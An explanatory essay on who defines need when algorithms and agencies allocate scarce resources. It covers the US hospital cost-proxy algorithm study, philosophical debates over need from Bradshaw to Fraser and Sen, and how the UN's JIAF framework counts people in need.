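# Who decides what people need when AI allocates scarce resources

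## How a judgement of need becomes an allocation

Hospitals, welfare offices and aid agencies rarely have enough food, cash, housing, carers' time or kidneys for everyone who needs them. An allocation system is the combination of rules, data, software and staff that such an organisation uses to decide who receives the scarce resource. Every allocation system contains a definition of need that somebody chose. Some systems are points tables that a clerk could work through by hand. Others use statistical models built from large sets of records, and agencies increasingly use language models for parts of the work.

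Imagine a 49-year-old American woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and early kidney disease, who gets her insurance through her job. Her hospital offers "high-risk care management", a programme that provides dedicated nurses, extra appointment slots and someone to coordinate her doctors. The programme is expensive, so few patients can have it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes how one large hospital chose them. At each enrolment period, software used the previous year's insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs, costs) to give every patient a score, and ranked patients by it. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile. For anyone above the 55th, the family doctor received a file and a prompt to consider enrolment.

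The invented patient works shifts and has no car. Last year she missed four appointments, none of which produced an insurance claim. Her score is at the 52nd percentile, so nothing prompts anyone to look at her case.

### Six decisions

Six choices that other people had made earlier kept her out, though nobody at the hospital turned her down. Every allocation system involves the same six choices, often without anyone having written them down as choices.

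The broadest decision is what counts as need. A legislature, a ministry or the programme's funder usually makes it in general terms; the hospital's version was "complex health needs". Who defines need matters a lot. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021), a review centred on American local government, notes that residents may see a problem as homelessness or poverty where officials see inefficiency, fraud or excess cost.

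Then someone decides whom to ask. The hospital asked nobody, because it already had the claims. In many welfare and aid programmes, an assessor questions or examines people and records the answers. The agency that pays for the interviews decides how many people to cover, and it may be few. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of the household registries that poorer countries use to target aid. The median registry covered 21% of households, while coverage was below 1% in Belize and above 99% in Argentina. Households outside the registry can't be ranked because they have no record in it.

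Need is rarely recorded directly, so the third decision is which measurable quantity to use as a proxy for it. Software vendors and statisticians usually make this choice, and it can look technical. A tool in Santa Clara County, California, combines data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will run up high public-service costs in the next year, so that the county can offer them permanent housing first. High costs may well go with high need, but Levy and colleagues point out that a young person who costs little now may suffer greatly and run up high costs later, and that women and immigrants may cost less for reasons unrelated to their need. If the county hasn't settled such questions before the modellers start, the modellers settle them by choosing what to predict.

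The fourth step is weighing the factors. In a points table, a committee of officials or clinicians debates and sets the weights. In a statistical model, a computer calculates the weights from past cases, and the modellers influence them by choosing which cases and which outcome to use. Whoever holds the budget generally sets the threshold, the score above or below which someone qualifies. A cutoff at the 97th percentile depends more on how many patients the nurses can take on than on any medical difference between patients at the 96th and 98th percentiles.

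Last, lawmakers and senior managers decide, sometimes by omission, who can change the result. An override lets a staff member replace the system's result with their own judgement, as the hospital's doctors could for patients in the middle band. In a review, the agency, a tribunal or a court reconsiders the decision at the affected person's request. Affected people, meaning those who receive the resource, are refused it or might need it, tend to enter the process at this stage, if at all. To ask for a review, the patient at the 52nd percentile would first have to find out that she had a score.

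### Rules, predictions and language models

In this field, "AI" or "the algorithm" can mean three different technologies. The first is hand-written rules, where people set the criteria and points in advance and a computer or a clerk applies them. The second is statistical prediction, which includes most machine learning. Software finds a pattern in past records that links people's traits to some outcome, such as next year's medical bills, and applies that pattern to new people. The third is a language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in response to instructions. An agency can give it an applicant's letter or a caseworker's notes and have it return a summary, a category or a recommended priority.

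Many systems that the public knows as AI are sets of fixed rules. When Stanford's medical centre placed senior administrators ahead of frontline staff for Covid-19 vaccines, its personnel blamed a "very complex algorithm" that "clearly didn't work right". Levy and colleagues reply that the algorithm worked as designed, because it carried out rules that the hospital's own decision-makers had set. Vague terminology also causes practical problems. New York City convened a task force on automated decision systems in 2018, and its members spent their first months unable to agree on what the term covered, including whether an Excel spreadsheet qualified.

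The technology mainly changes where someone has to look to find out who decided. Hand-written criteria sit in a document that an outsider can read and dispute line by line. With a predictive model, the outcome it predicts matters most, and that may be described only in a vendor's technical papers. With a language model, the definition of need lies partly in the written instructions and partly in patterns learned in training, which nobody at the agency chose and which are hard to inspect. An agency that tells a language model to "rank these applicants by vulnerability" has still made all six decisions, some by leaving them to the model.

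More complex technology is not always worth using. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a system for identifying German job seekers at risk of being out of work for a year or more, using a 2% sample of the country's labour-market records. Nearly all of the useful information came from people's past dealings with the employment agency, and adding other groups of data improved the selection very little. The researchers suggest that a simple decision rule based on that history might be enough.

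### Need, benefit and the ways to ration

Need here means how badly off someone is now, and benefit means how much the resource would improve their situation. The two are easy to confuse because they often coincide. A person in the last days of an illness may have the greatest need on the ward but gain nothing from another week of intensive treatment. Similarly, a job seeker with decent prospects may gain more from a training course than one whose prospects are too poor for any course to help.

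Health systems that run care management programmes want to find the patients who would benefit most. Estimating benefit directly is hard because it means comparing each patient's future with and without the programme. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, health systems usually assume that patients with the greatest care needs will benefit most, and then predict needs. The assumption is plausible for a patient with badly managed diabetes, but less so for one whose condition no nurse can do much about.

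An organisation can ration by need, by benefit, or by neither:

- Worst-off first gives the resource to whoever is in the greatest need, even where it will help them only a little.
- Greatest benefit gives it to whoever will gain most, which can mean passing over the person in the worst state.
- A queue serves people in the order they applied, so it favours those who heard early and can afford to wait.
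- A lottery gives everyone eligible the same chance and requires no ranking among them.
- Equal shares divides the resource among all who qualify, which works for rice or cash and not for a kidney.

Real programmes mix these methods, for instance by admitting only people above a threshold of need and then placing them in a queue. An agency with a hundred places and a deadline will use one of these methods or a mix of them, whatever its view of the older and deeper philosophical disagreements about what a need is.

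### The arithmetic of scarcity

Critics of an allocation system often point to the number of needy people it misses. Some of those people would miss out under any ranking because there are too few places. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places in a programme, and 300 of them are in need by the programme's own definition. Even a perfect ranking, which gives every place to someone in need, leaves 200 needy applicants without a place.

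Suppose the ranking is imperfect, and 70 places go to people in need and 30 to people who are not. Serving someone who is not in need is an inclusion error, and the rate here is 30%. Leaving out someone who is in need is an exclusion error. Of the 300 people in need, 230 now go without, or 77%, compared with 67% under the perfect ranking. The ranking's mistakes account for 10 percentage points of that 77%, and scarcity accounts for the other 67.

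| Method | Places | Places going to people in need | Inclusion error | People in need who go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 100 | 100 | 0% | 200 of 300 (67%) |
| Imperfect ranking | 100 | 70 | 30% | 230 of 300 (77%) |
| Lottery among all applicants, on average | 100 | 30 | 70% | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Imperfect ranking, more places | 150 | 105 | 30% | 195 of 300 (65%) |

The lottery row shows that the imperfect ranking does 13 points better than chance. In the last row, 50 extra places help slightly more people in need than perfecting the ranking would, if the ranking stays equally accurate as the programme grows. That assumption is optimistic, because later places usually go to less clear-cut cases.

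Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied a version of whether a planner with spare money should buy more places or more accuracy. They used survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households, about a third of them below the international poverty line of $3 a day. In their simulation, interviewing a household cost $13 and a cash transfer cost $100, both adjusted for local prices. They first measured success by the number of poor households the programme reached. By that measure, a small increase in places did far more good than a small increase in interviews, but places cost about eight times as much, and a typical programme that interviewed a fifth of households and paid 5% already split its money sensibly between the two.

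The researchers then replaced the head count, which treats every household below the line alike, however poor, with a measure standard in development economics that gives more credit for a dollar the less a household has. With the value they chose for its one adjustable setting, the gain from paying an amount *b* to a household living on *w* is ½ × (1/*w*² − 1/(*w* + *b*)²). On this measure, $100 for a household living on $500 a year counts about seven times as much as $100 for one living on $1,000, whereas the head count scores the two payments equally if both households are below the line. The change of measure reversed the advice, although no household's circumstances had changed. The same typical programme should now pay fewer households and interview more, and a new programme should spend much of its early budget on data. The researchers remark that planners often choose such measures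 "somewhat arbitrarily".

All the percentages in this kind of exercise also depend on the programme's definition of need, which the exercise doesn't test. If the definition or its proxy is wrong, an allocation system can have a low measured error and still miss the people it was meant to find.

### Predicting cost to find the sick: the US hospital algorithm

That happened in the programme described at the start of this section. The software was one of a group of commercial tools that, by industry estimates, American health systems and insurers applied to roughly 200 million people a year. The hospital wanted to find its sickest patients, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Predicting cost was standard in the industry and reasonable, since sick people do cost more on average and insurers record costs carefully.

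Obermeyer and colleagues had data that outside researchers rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients whom the hospital treated between 2013 and 2015. They compared what happened to patients with the same score during the year the score was meant to predict.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures stayed close at the top of the range. An auditor who checked only whether the predictions came true would have passed it. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings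 and laboratory tests also showed worse health among Black patients at equal scores, including more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure, so the gap was not an artefact of how doctors enter diagnoses.

The racial gap arose because the algorithm used predicted medical spending as a proxy for need, although race was not an input. Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their costs were lower for specialists and planned surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers list likely reasons, including transport, jobs and child care that make appointments hard to keep, distrust of the health system, and doctors' differing treatment of Black patients. Because spending reflects the care people receive, an accurate forecast of spending reproduces unequal access to care.

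To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. News reports highlighted the second figure, and Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, presented it as the share an accurate algorithm should have identified. It is better read as a measure of the gap, because the simulation sorted patients by illnesses already in their records, which a forecast would have had to predict.

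A second experiment better shows what a hospital could achieve. The team trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the quantity each predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
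|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that aimed to save money would have had some reason to keep the old version. The count of chronic conditions is itself only a proxy for illness, since it leaves out undiagnosed conditions.

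Letting doctors override the scores did little to correct this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band, at the same enrolment rates, would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

All this describes software from the 2010s. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a replacement target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. In a first test, this cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, attributes the algorithm to the company Optum and lists a news report that New York's insurance regulator would investigate it.

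However, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) still describes tools for these programmes as often built to predict spending. Researchers have since focused on catching bad proxies earlier. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) proposes a "proxy audit" before deployment, in which the developer and hospital would have to establish what the predicted quantity measures, and for whom. It adds that a fair list of names does not guarantee fair enrolment, because people must still be reachable, trust the offer and navigate the system.

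A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bars health providers that take federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, notes that the term includes flowcharts for triage (sorting patients by priority), so it covers hand-written rules as well as software. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify the risk of discrimination in tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits, but HHS lets them choose how. The cost algorithm didn't use race as an input, but it did use age and sex, so this duty would probably have applied to it.

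Providers had to comply by May 2025. By then, according to the American College of Radiology, a reorganisation and shifting priorities at HHS had made enforcement harder to predict. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity that October, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force.

In July 2026, however, HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Under that liability, a practice could be unlawful because of its effects. The department will now consider statistical disparities only alongside other evidence of intentional discrimination. Obermeyer and colleagues had found a large racial disparity, but no intent to discriminate, in an algorithm whose makers had excluded race.

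## The dispute over who may define another person's needs

The researchers who exposed the American hospital's cost algorithm corrected it by measuring need by chronic illness instead of medical spending. Illness is the better measure for a care programme, but both measures define need from the outside. Nobody asked the patients, some of whom might have said that they mostly needed a lift to the clinic or a boss who let them leave work early. People were arguing about how much such answers should count long before hospitals used software to rank patients.

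### One widow, four answers

Bradshaw (1972), in *Taxonomy of social need*, pointed out that British administrators and researchers used the word "need" for four different things, often without making clear which one they meant:

- Normative need is a shortfall from a standard that an expert or official has laid down.
- Felt need is what people say they want when someone asks them.
- Expressed need is felt need turned into action, such as joining a waiting list.
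- Comparative need exists when someone lacks a service that other people with the same characteristics already receive.

His worked example is a council that wants to know how many older people need its housing. An 81-year-old widow in the area might live alone in a small house that she rents from a private landlord.

An older woman lives alone in a home with a bathroom at the top of a steep staircase. The council counts older people as in need if their home is overcrowded or lacks a basic amenity, so she has no normative need. When an assessor asks whether she would like to move, she says no, she misses company, so she has no felt need for housing either. But on paper she has an expressed need, because her husband put both their names on the council's waiting list before he died and nobody has removed them. She also has a comparative need, because most of the council's tenants are also over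 75, alone and unsteady on their feet.

That makes two yeses and two noes. An occupational therapist who saw the stairs might change one no to a yes, since experts can hold conflicting standards.

Bradshaw's scheme leaves out people who demand a service without feeling a need for it. Four yes-or-no measures give 16 combinations, but he counts only 12 because he assumes that the four with demand and no felt need don't occur. He acknowledges that real waiting lists are messier. People stay on them after their problem has gone away, and councils may keep others off, such as homeowners or anyone who refused a first offer.

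The other measures have faults too. People may not feel a need for a service they have never heard of, or may not want to admit that they are losing their independence. Comparative need reproduces whatever the agency did before, and is the closest of the four to statistical prediction. Some health authorities of the time kept registers of babies at risk, picking them out by signs that had accompanied disability in the past, such as a forceps delivery or an older mother. A model trained on data about past recipients of a service does something similar with more variables, and may well miss the kinds of people staff overlooked before.

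Bradshaw wanted researchers to count the people in each combination, so that policymakers could decide openly which combinations were "real need". He didn't try to pick the correct measure. A council might, for instance, put badly housed people who had never applied ahead of applicants whose homes already met its standard. This is an improvement on first come, first served, but the council still makes all the decisions, and the widow who answers one survey question has no say in how much her answer counts.

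### When the supplier also makes the diagnosis

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, argued in the essay "Disabling Professions" and in *Toward a History of Needs* (1977) that modern professions create the needs they then serve. A plumber waits for someone with a leak, but Illich thought doctors, teachers and social workers also claim the authority to tell people what they lack, often with the law behind the remedies they prescribe.

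He gave the argument a history in his entry "Needs" for Sachs's *The Development Dictionary*, a critical glossary of the language of foreign aid. In older societies, he claims, people had necessities, which they endured, and desires, which they didn't expect anyone to satisfy. A modern need is a measurable lack that an expert identifies and an institution promises to fill. In 1949 President Truman still spoke of poor countries' aspirations. In 1961 Kennedy spoke of mass misery that the rich had a duty to relieve. By 1973 Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, was invoking "minimal norms of human decency", which the bank's staff translated into indicators with a price. Welfare had become the work of agents who define need, certify it and supervise the remedy, "with or without the needy's approval".

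A diagnosis can be correct even when the person making it profits from it. Kidney specialists earn their living from dialysis, and a patient whose kidneys have failed will still die without it. Illich is also willing to overrule people about their own needs. He describes most living adults as "addicted to electric power, synthetic clothing, junk food and travel", and expects women's need for full-time jobs to be hard to dislodge. If a woman told him she needed a job, he would claim to know better, which is roughly what he complains of in others. He also offers no help to an official who must choose among a thousand applicants for a hundred places. His argument still supports the narrower point that if one organisation defines a need, certifies who has it and earns its income from meeting it, someone else should check the definition.

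Emergency aid shows how such definitions come about. Glasman (2020), in *Humanitarianism and the Quantification of Human Needs*, traces impartiality through the history of the Red Cross. For Henry Dunant, its nineteenth-century founder, impartiality meant not discriminating between victims. In the 1940s and 1950s the Red Cross lawyer Jean Pictet added proportion, so that more help would go where need was greater. An agency can follow that rule only if it can compare needs, and by then it could draw on a lot of science, including calorie accounting, poverty lines and Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human motives. Glasman calls this body of work "needology". Its contributors disagreed about a lot, but they shared a belief that needs are partly hidden, even from the people who have them.

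Aid workers identify acute malnutrition by wrapping a tape around a child's upper arm. The tape suited agencies that wanted figures that didn't depend on anyone's testimony. The tropical doctors who invented it knew that malnutrition affects bodies differently. Some of their colleagues wanted local or ethnic standards, but these were politically impossible after the Holocaust and the end of empire. Glasman writes that people forgot the doubts once the threshold was built into a plastic tape.

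The Sphere Project, through which aid organisations wrote common minimum standards after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, had similar trouble. One widely used threshold for an emergency was one death per 10,000 people per day. That was far too high for rich countries and close to normal in the poorest ones, so Sphere switched to regional thresholds. From 2011 the threshold was 1.07 in sub-Saharan Africa and 0.03 in industrialised countries, so the death rate had to be about 35 times as high in sub-Saharan Africa to count as an emergency. Experts were also willing to set a minimum diet for refugees everywhere, but not minimum wages or working conditions in the camps.

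Unlike Illich, Glasman doesn't want to stop quantifying needs. In a 2024 discussion of Glasman's *Humanitarianism and the Quantification of Human Needs*, Sphere's director, William Anderson, defended common yardsticks because agencies without them work in the dark. Dennis Dijkzeul, a professor of conflict studies, added that donors would often not know which projects to fund, and said that "you can easily criticize quantification, but you cannot easily do without it". He is right, because a tape around the arm can identify a starving child whose family has come to think that thin children are normal. But the tape doesn't help anyone find out whether the child's mother would put food, firewood or a safe road first.

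### Shelter, but what kind?

In *The Struggle over Needs* (1989), the American philosopher Nancy Fraser observes that claims about need have the form "A needs X in order to Y". Very general claims cause no trouble, since everyone agrees that homeless people need shelter in order to live. Fraser calls this a thin need. People start to disagree when someone asks what kind of shelter, which could be permission to sleep undisturbed beside a hot-air vent, a bed in a hostel, or a permanent home. If it is a home, people may also need a rent subsidy, a job or day care in order to keep it, and the city may need rent control in order to have enough homes. Each answer raises further needs, and people usually disagree more the further the chain goes.

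Fraser separates three struggles over needs: whether a need is a public matter at all, what would satisfy it, and whether anyone will provide it. People debating welfare tend to skip to provision, as if the first two were settled, and Fraser complains that expert language helps them do so. If only family lawyers, social workers and students of "deviancy" discuss wife-beating, it remains a problem of troubled households, and men's power over women drops out of the discussion. In an earlier essay on American welfare, Fraser wrote that welfare practices give disputable readings of women's needs "an aura of facticity". A vulnerability score of 7 out of 10 has this aura, even though it can reflect a decision that would lack it if stated plainly, such as "we decided that hospital visits matter more than fear".

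All this concerns who has the power to interpret needs. It doesn't yet establish whether the experts have got any particular need wrong.

### Harm as an outside standard

In "Claims of Need" (1985), the British philosopher David Wiggins gave the best-known account of why a need isn't just a strong wish. Some needs are only means to an optional end, as when someone needs a ticket to see a film. In the stricter sense that carries moral weight, a person needs *x* if, things being as they are, that person will suffer serious harm without it. Whether this is true depends on the world and not on anyone's state of mind, so a diabetic who has never heard of insulin, and therefore can't want it, still needs it.

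Wiggins's definition also helps an allocator compare needs, because they can differ in how grave the harm is, how soon it will come and whether a substitute would do. But he accepted that ideas of harm vary somewhat between cultures and are open to argument, so an allocator using his definition must still judge what counts as harm.

In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough define serious harm as being unable to take part in social life and pursue whatever one values. A monk and a banker want different things, but neither can pursue them without physical health and enough autonomy to choose and act. From these two universal needs, Doyal and Gough derive eleven more specific ones, including food and water, housing, health care, physical security and close relationships. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Exploring unmet need* cites their theory as an example of the universal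 approach, and adds that what counts as adequate changes with the period, the culture and a person's stage of life. The theory allows for this because it distinguishes needs from the things that satisfy them. For example, a felt tent and a council flat can both meet the need for housing.

Fraser had already objected to theories of this type. The philosopher David Braybrooke had recommended a thin concept of need because it could help to settle policy "without having to descend into the melee". Fraser answered that the important political questions are in the melee. She seems right about the homeless, since a universal need for housing doesn't settle whether they need a hostel bed or a permanent home. But the universal account does rule out some answers. A city that offers homeless people a hot-air vent has failed them, even if the whole city council regards it as shelter.

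Cultural variation doesn't refute such a standard either. In *Participatory Artificial Intelligence in Public Social Services* (2025), Ahrweiler introduces studies of welfare assessment in nine countries by observing that who counts as needy and deserving depends on culture and negotiation. Agencies in Estonia and India use different criteria, which is good evidence that people make the criteria but no evidence that all the criteria are equally good.

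### Wishes that shrink to fit

Asking people what they need can also mislead, as the economist Amartya Sen argued in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). He drew on a health survey of Singur, near Calcutta, from 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen thought the widows were not healthier but had learned to expect little and no longer saw their condition as worth reporting. A clinic that allocated places by self-report would have given nearly all of them to the widowers.

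Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in a village without reliable clean water in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently had no sense of grievance about it. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker. Fraser is on the other side of the dispute about standards, but she also accepts that members of subordinated groups commonly internalise interpretations of their needs that work against them.

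So people on both sides agree that it happens. They disagree about what it permits an outsider to do.

The evidence from Singur strongly supports the conclusion that people can have needs they don't voice, so an agency should look for people who haven't complained and offer them help. It gives much weaker support for refusing a request, because people who have adapted to deprivation ask for too little. An official who thinks an applicant is exaggerating needs other evidence. Wrongly refusing a request can also do more harm than making an unwanted offer. The widow can decline a flat she doesn't want, although the offer may delay someone else's, but if the council rejects her request for one she badly needs, she loses it.

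Nussbaum's own example is a case of finding a better way to ask people what they need. The women in Andhra Pradesh stated different needs after they had new information and a chance to talk, and nobody overruled them. Her general theory also holds that governments should give people real options but leave adults free not to use them, so someone with plenty of food may still choose to fast.

An outsider can easily mistake a prudent choice for an adaptive preference, meaning one shaped by deprivation. A labourer who says she doesn't need the clinic may have calculated that a visit would cost her a day's pay. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argues that development workers who suspect adaptive preferences should decide what to do with the people concerned.

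The diagnosis is also hard to disprove if every disagreement counts as evidence for it. And a tight budget can lower officials' standard of need, just as hardship lowers what people wish for. As Bradshaw noted, an expert's idea of need may depend on how much money the expert thinks should go to meeting it.

Somebody has to judge what toddlers and unconscious patients need, because they can't say so themselves, however well they are asked. For toddlers, this is a good argument for using an arm tape to check for malnutrition. When competent adults have adapted to having little, that justifies making them more offers and asking them better questions, but very rarely anything more.

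### When a community gets it wrong

Many critics of experts would let the affected community define its own needs. This raises the question of whether a community can be mistaken about them, and Fraser's view at first seems to rule this out. *On Nancy Fraser's "Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation"*, a 1988 reply to her earlier essay, objected that she "leaves needs without foundation".

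In her 1989 conclusion, Fraser denies both that any group has a privileged view of needs and that every interpretation is as good as any other. She proposes two tests: how inclusive and equal the discussion that produced an interpretation was, and whether accepting it would put some groups at a disadvantage compared with others. A village meeting that keeps out the lowest caste fails the first test, while an open meeting that votes to put a new well where only the richer households can use it fails the second.

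Suppose the soil around a mountain village has too little iodine and nearly everyone there has a goitre. All the adults speak at a meeting, no group is worse off than another, and they agree that they need a road and don't need iodised salt. The decision passes both of Fraser's tests, but it is a mistake because iodine deficiency can damage children's brains before birth. One could reply that the children are a disadvantaged group, but that reply relies on a medical judgement from outside the meeting. Fraser's tests are good at detecting injustice but poor at detecting shared ignorance. They work better alongside a thin standard of harm like Wiggins's, which Fraser could probably accept as long as its application stayed open to argument.

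Members of a community often disagree about what they need. Fraser notes that feminists argued intensely over the claim to speak for "women". Suppose that 900 residents of a refugee camp want firewood and 100 disabled residents want latrines they can reach. If both requests are treated as preferences, the majority wins. But if people without a usable latrine will suffer serious harm, they still need one even when the vote is nine to one against them. The problem is practical, because some aid programmes already ask neighbours to rank one another's households.

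Fraser's remedy is to turn justified needs into social rights. She observes that conservatives have traditionally preferred to give aid on the basis of need because doing so creates no entitlement. A right would give the disabled residents a claim against both the agency and their neighbours. An agency that steps in on their behalf is responding to members whom local judgement left out, not just putting its own expertise above that judgement. To respond to them, it has to ask them separately, since the camp's leaders may not mention them.

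Rights can't settle every dispute. Two patients may have an equal right to treatment when there is only one liver. Residents may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a school matters more than a clinic. Such disputes can arise without anyone being mistaken, and the losers can fairly demand a proper say in the process that settles them.

### Three kinds of authority

"Who should define need?" combines three claims to authority, and someone can have a good claim of one kind without having either of the others.

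Whoever sets the general definition of need decides what counts as serious harm and which harms a programme exists to prevent. Experts have a strong claim to be heard, because villagers can't detect iodine deficiency just by looking at each other. But the definition also involves a judgement about what a society should tolerate, and medical training gives no special authority over that. The public and the people who will live with the result also have a claim to share in that judgement.

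A person is the main authority on the facts of their own life. A widow, for example, knows whether she can manage the stairs at night and what she would lose by moving. She can be wrong, or too proud to admit a fall, so an assessor may ask again or look at the staircase. But the assessor should overrule her only with evidence about her in particular, not a theory about how old people understate their problems.

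Deciding whose needs come first requires a different kind of authority. The widow can't know how the others on the list are living, and she has an interest in the outcome. A doctor can estimate how long each of two patients would live with a new liver, but medical knowledge isn't enough to decide whether the sicker patient or the one with more years to gain should have it. That choice needs a public process that is accountable to the people who lose by it.

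A score combines all three in a single number. The choice of questions reflects the definition of need, the answers record the facts, and the weights set the priorities. If the widow complains that her score is wrong because she can't climb her stairs, an official can reply that experts designed the scoring, which may be true but doesn't address her complaint.

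## How the United Nations counts people in need

Before an aid agency chooses which households to help, officials have decided how many people in each district are in need. The United Nations and its partner organisations make that count every year for most large crises, then use it to ask governments for money. They give each place, usually a district, a number of people in need and a grade for how bad things are, but they don't score individual people or families.

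The United Nations counts people in need using the Joint and Intersectoral Analysis Framework (JIAF). The *JIAF 2.0 Technical Manual* (2023) describes the current version. The JIAF Global Partnership, which included UN agencies, large charities and several aid donors, including the American, British and Canadian governments, wrote the manual. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) runs the process.

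### How a district gets its number

Under the framework, people are in need if a crisis has disrupted or threatens their safety, rights, living conditions or livelihoods, and they can't get back to normal in a reasonable time without extra help. Analysts in each country apply this definition in three stages to produce a figure, with four to six days of joint meetings in total.

OCHA first drafts a description of the crisis, and representatives of UN agencies, charities and other partners meet for about a day to agree on which areas and groups to analyse. The usual unit is the second level of local government, roughly a district. Smaller units show more detail, but the partnership warns that countries which analysed hundreds of them often lacked the data to do it properly.

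Then each sector group counts people in need separately, using its own definition and methods. A sector group, or "cluster" in UN language, brings together the organisations in a country that work on one kind of need, such as food, health, shelter, or water and sanitation. The food group, for example, counts people who get less than about 2,100 kilocalories a day, or who can feed themselves only through damaging measures such as selling the tools they work with. Each group also grades how severe the need in its field is in the district, from 1 (little or no deprivation) to 5 (collapse of basic services).

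Finally, OCHA puts the figures into one spreadsheet, which takes the highest sector figure in each district as the number of people in need there. The national total is the sum of these district figures. The partnership calls this the Mosaic Method.

In a district of 100,000 people after a drought, the food group might report 60,000 people in need, the water group 36,000 and the health group 24,000, with all other groups reporting fewer. The district's figure would be the highest of these, 60,000. Adding the three would give 120,000, more people than live there, because many people lack several things at once. But taking the highest figure assumes that everyone who lacks water or health care also lacks food. If some of them have enough food, the true number is above 60,000 and could be as high as 100,000.

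The spreadsheet also flags a result as suspicious if the second-highest figure is more than 30% below the highest, or the third more than 50% below. Here the gaps are 40% and 60%, so the food group has to justify its figure at a second joint meeting. If the other groups accept the explanation, the district's figure stays at 60,000. If they don't, and the food group won't revise its figure, the meeting can use the second-highest figure, 36,000. When the meeting can't agree, outside specialists advise, and the dispute can go up to the Humanitarian Coordinator, the senior UN aid official in the country.

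The severity grade for the whole district follows a different rule. A district is in phase 3 ("severe") if at least four sectors grade it 3 or worse, and in phase 4 ("extreme") if at least four grade it 4 or worse. Phase 5 ("catastrophic") requires two sectors at 5 and two more at 4 or worse. Suppose the food group grades the district 4, the water and health groups grade it 3, and the nutrition group grades it 2 because the children haven't lost much weight yet. If every other sector is also at 2, only three sectors are at 3 or worse, so the district is in phase 2.

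Analysts check that result against data on deaths, malnutrition, epidemics, how households are coping, and human rights violations. If this evidence points to a clearly different phase, they discuss the district and agree on the phase that fits best.

How analysts divide the map can also change the total. Suppose they split the invented district in two. The north has 50,000 people short of food and 6,000 short of water, while the south has 10,000 short of food and 30,000 short of water. The highest figures in the two areas are 50,000 and 30,000, so the total rises from 60,000 to 80,000 even though no one's needs have changed. As long as the sector figures stay the same, merging areas can lower a total built this way but never raise it.

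### Who is in the room

The partnership wants "those directly affected" to contribute what they know. But it lists sector groups, UN agencies, charities, civil society and "relevant partners" as attendees at the joint meetings, and reserves no places for people living through the crisis. Most of these people take part, if at all, by answering a survey that someone else wrote, and others decide which facts about their lives amount to need. Country teams also collect complaints and opinions, but mostly to plan the aid that follows the count.

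The averages can also hide differences between groups. If analysts have no separate data on girls, the manual allows them to multiply the total number of people in need by the girls' share of the population. A district with 10,000 people in need and a population that is 30% girls would have an estimated 3,000 girls in need. This calculation cannot show that girls are worse off than boys, and the partnership tells analysts to state that limitation when they use it.

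### From 239 million to 87 million

OCHA gathers the national counts into a yearly appeal. Its *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) put the number of people in need at 239 million. Aid organisations aimed to help 135 million of them, or 56%, at a cost of $33 billion. They gave first priority to 87 million of those 135 million, at a cost of $23 billion.

In June 2025, after donors sharply cut their budgets, the UN's aid chief, Tom Fletcher, launched a "hyper-prioritised" appeal for the most urgent, life-threatening needs. According to Concern Worldwide, an Irish charity, it covered 114.4 million people, 38.3% of those in need. Fletcher said the full appeal still stood and, in OCHA's launch statement, called the narrower version "the tip of the iceberg".

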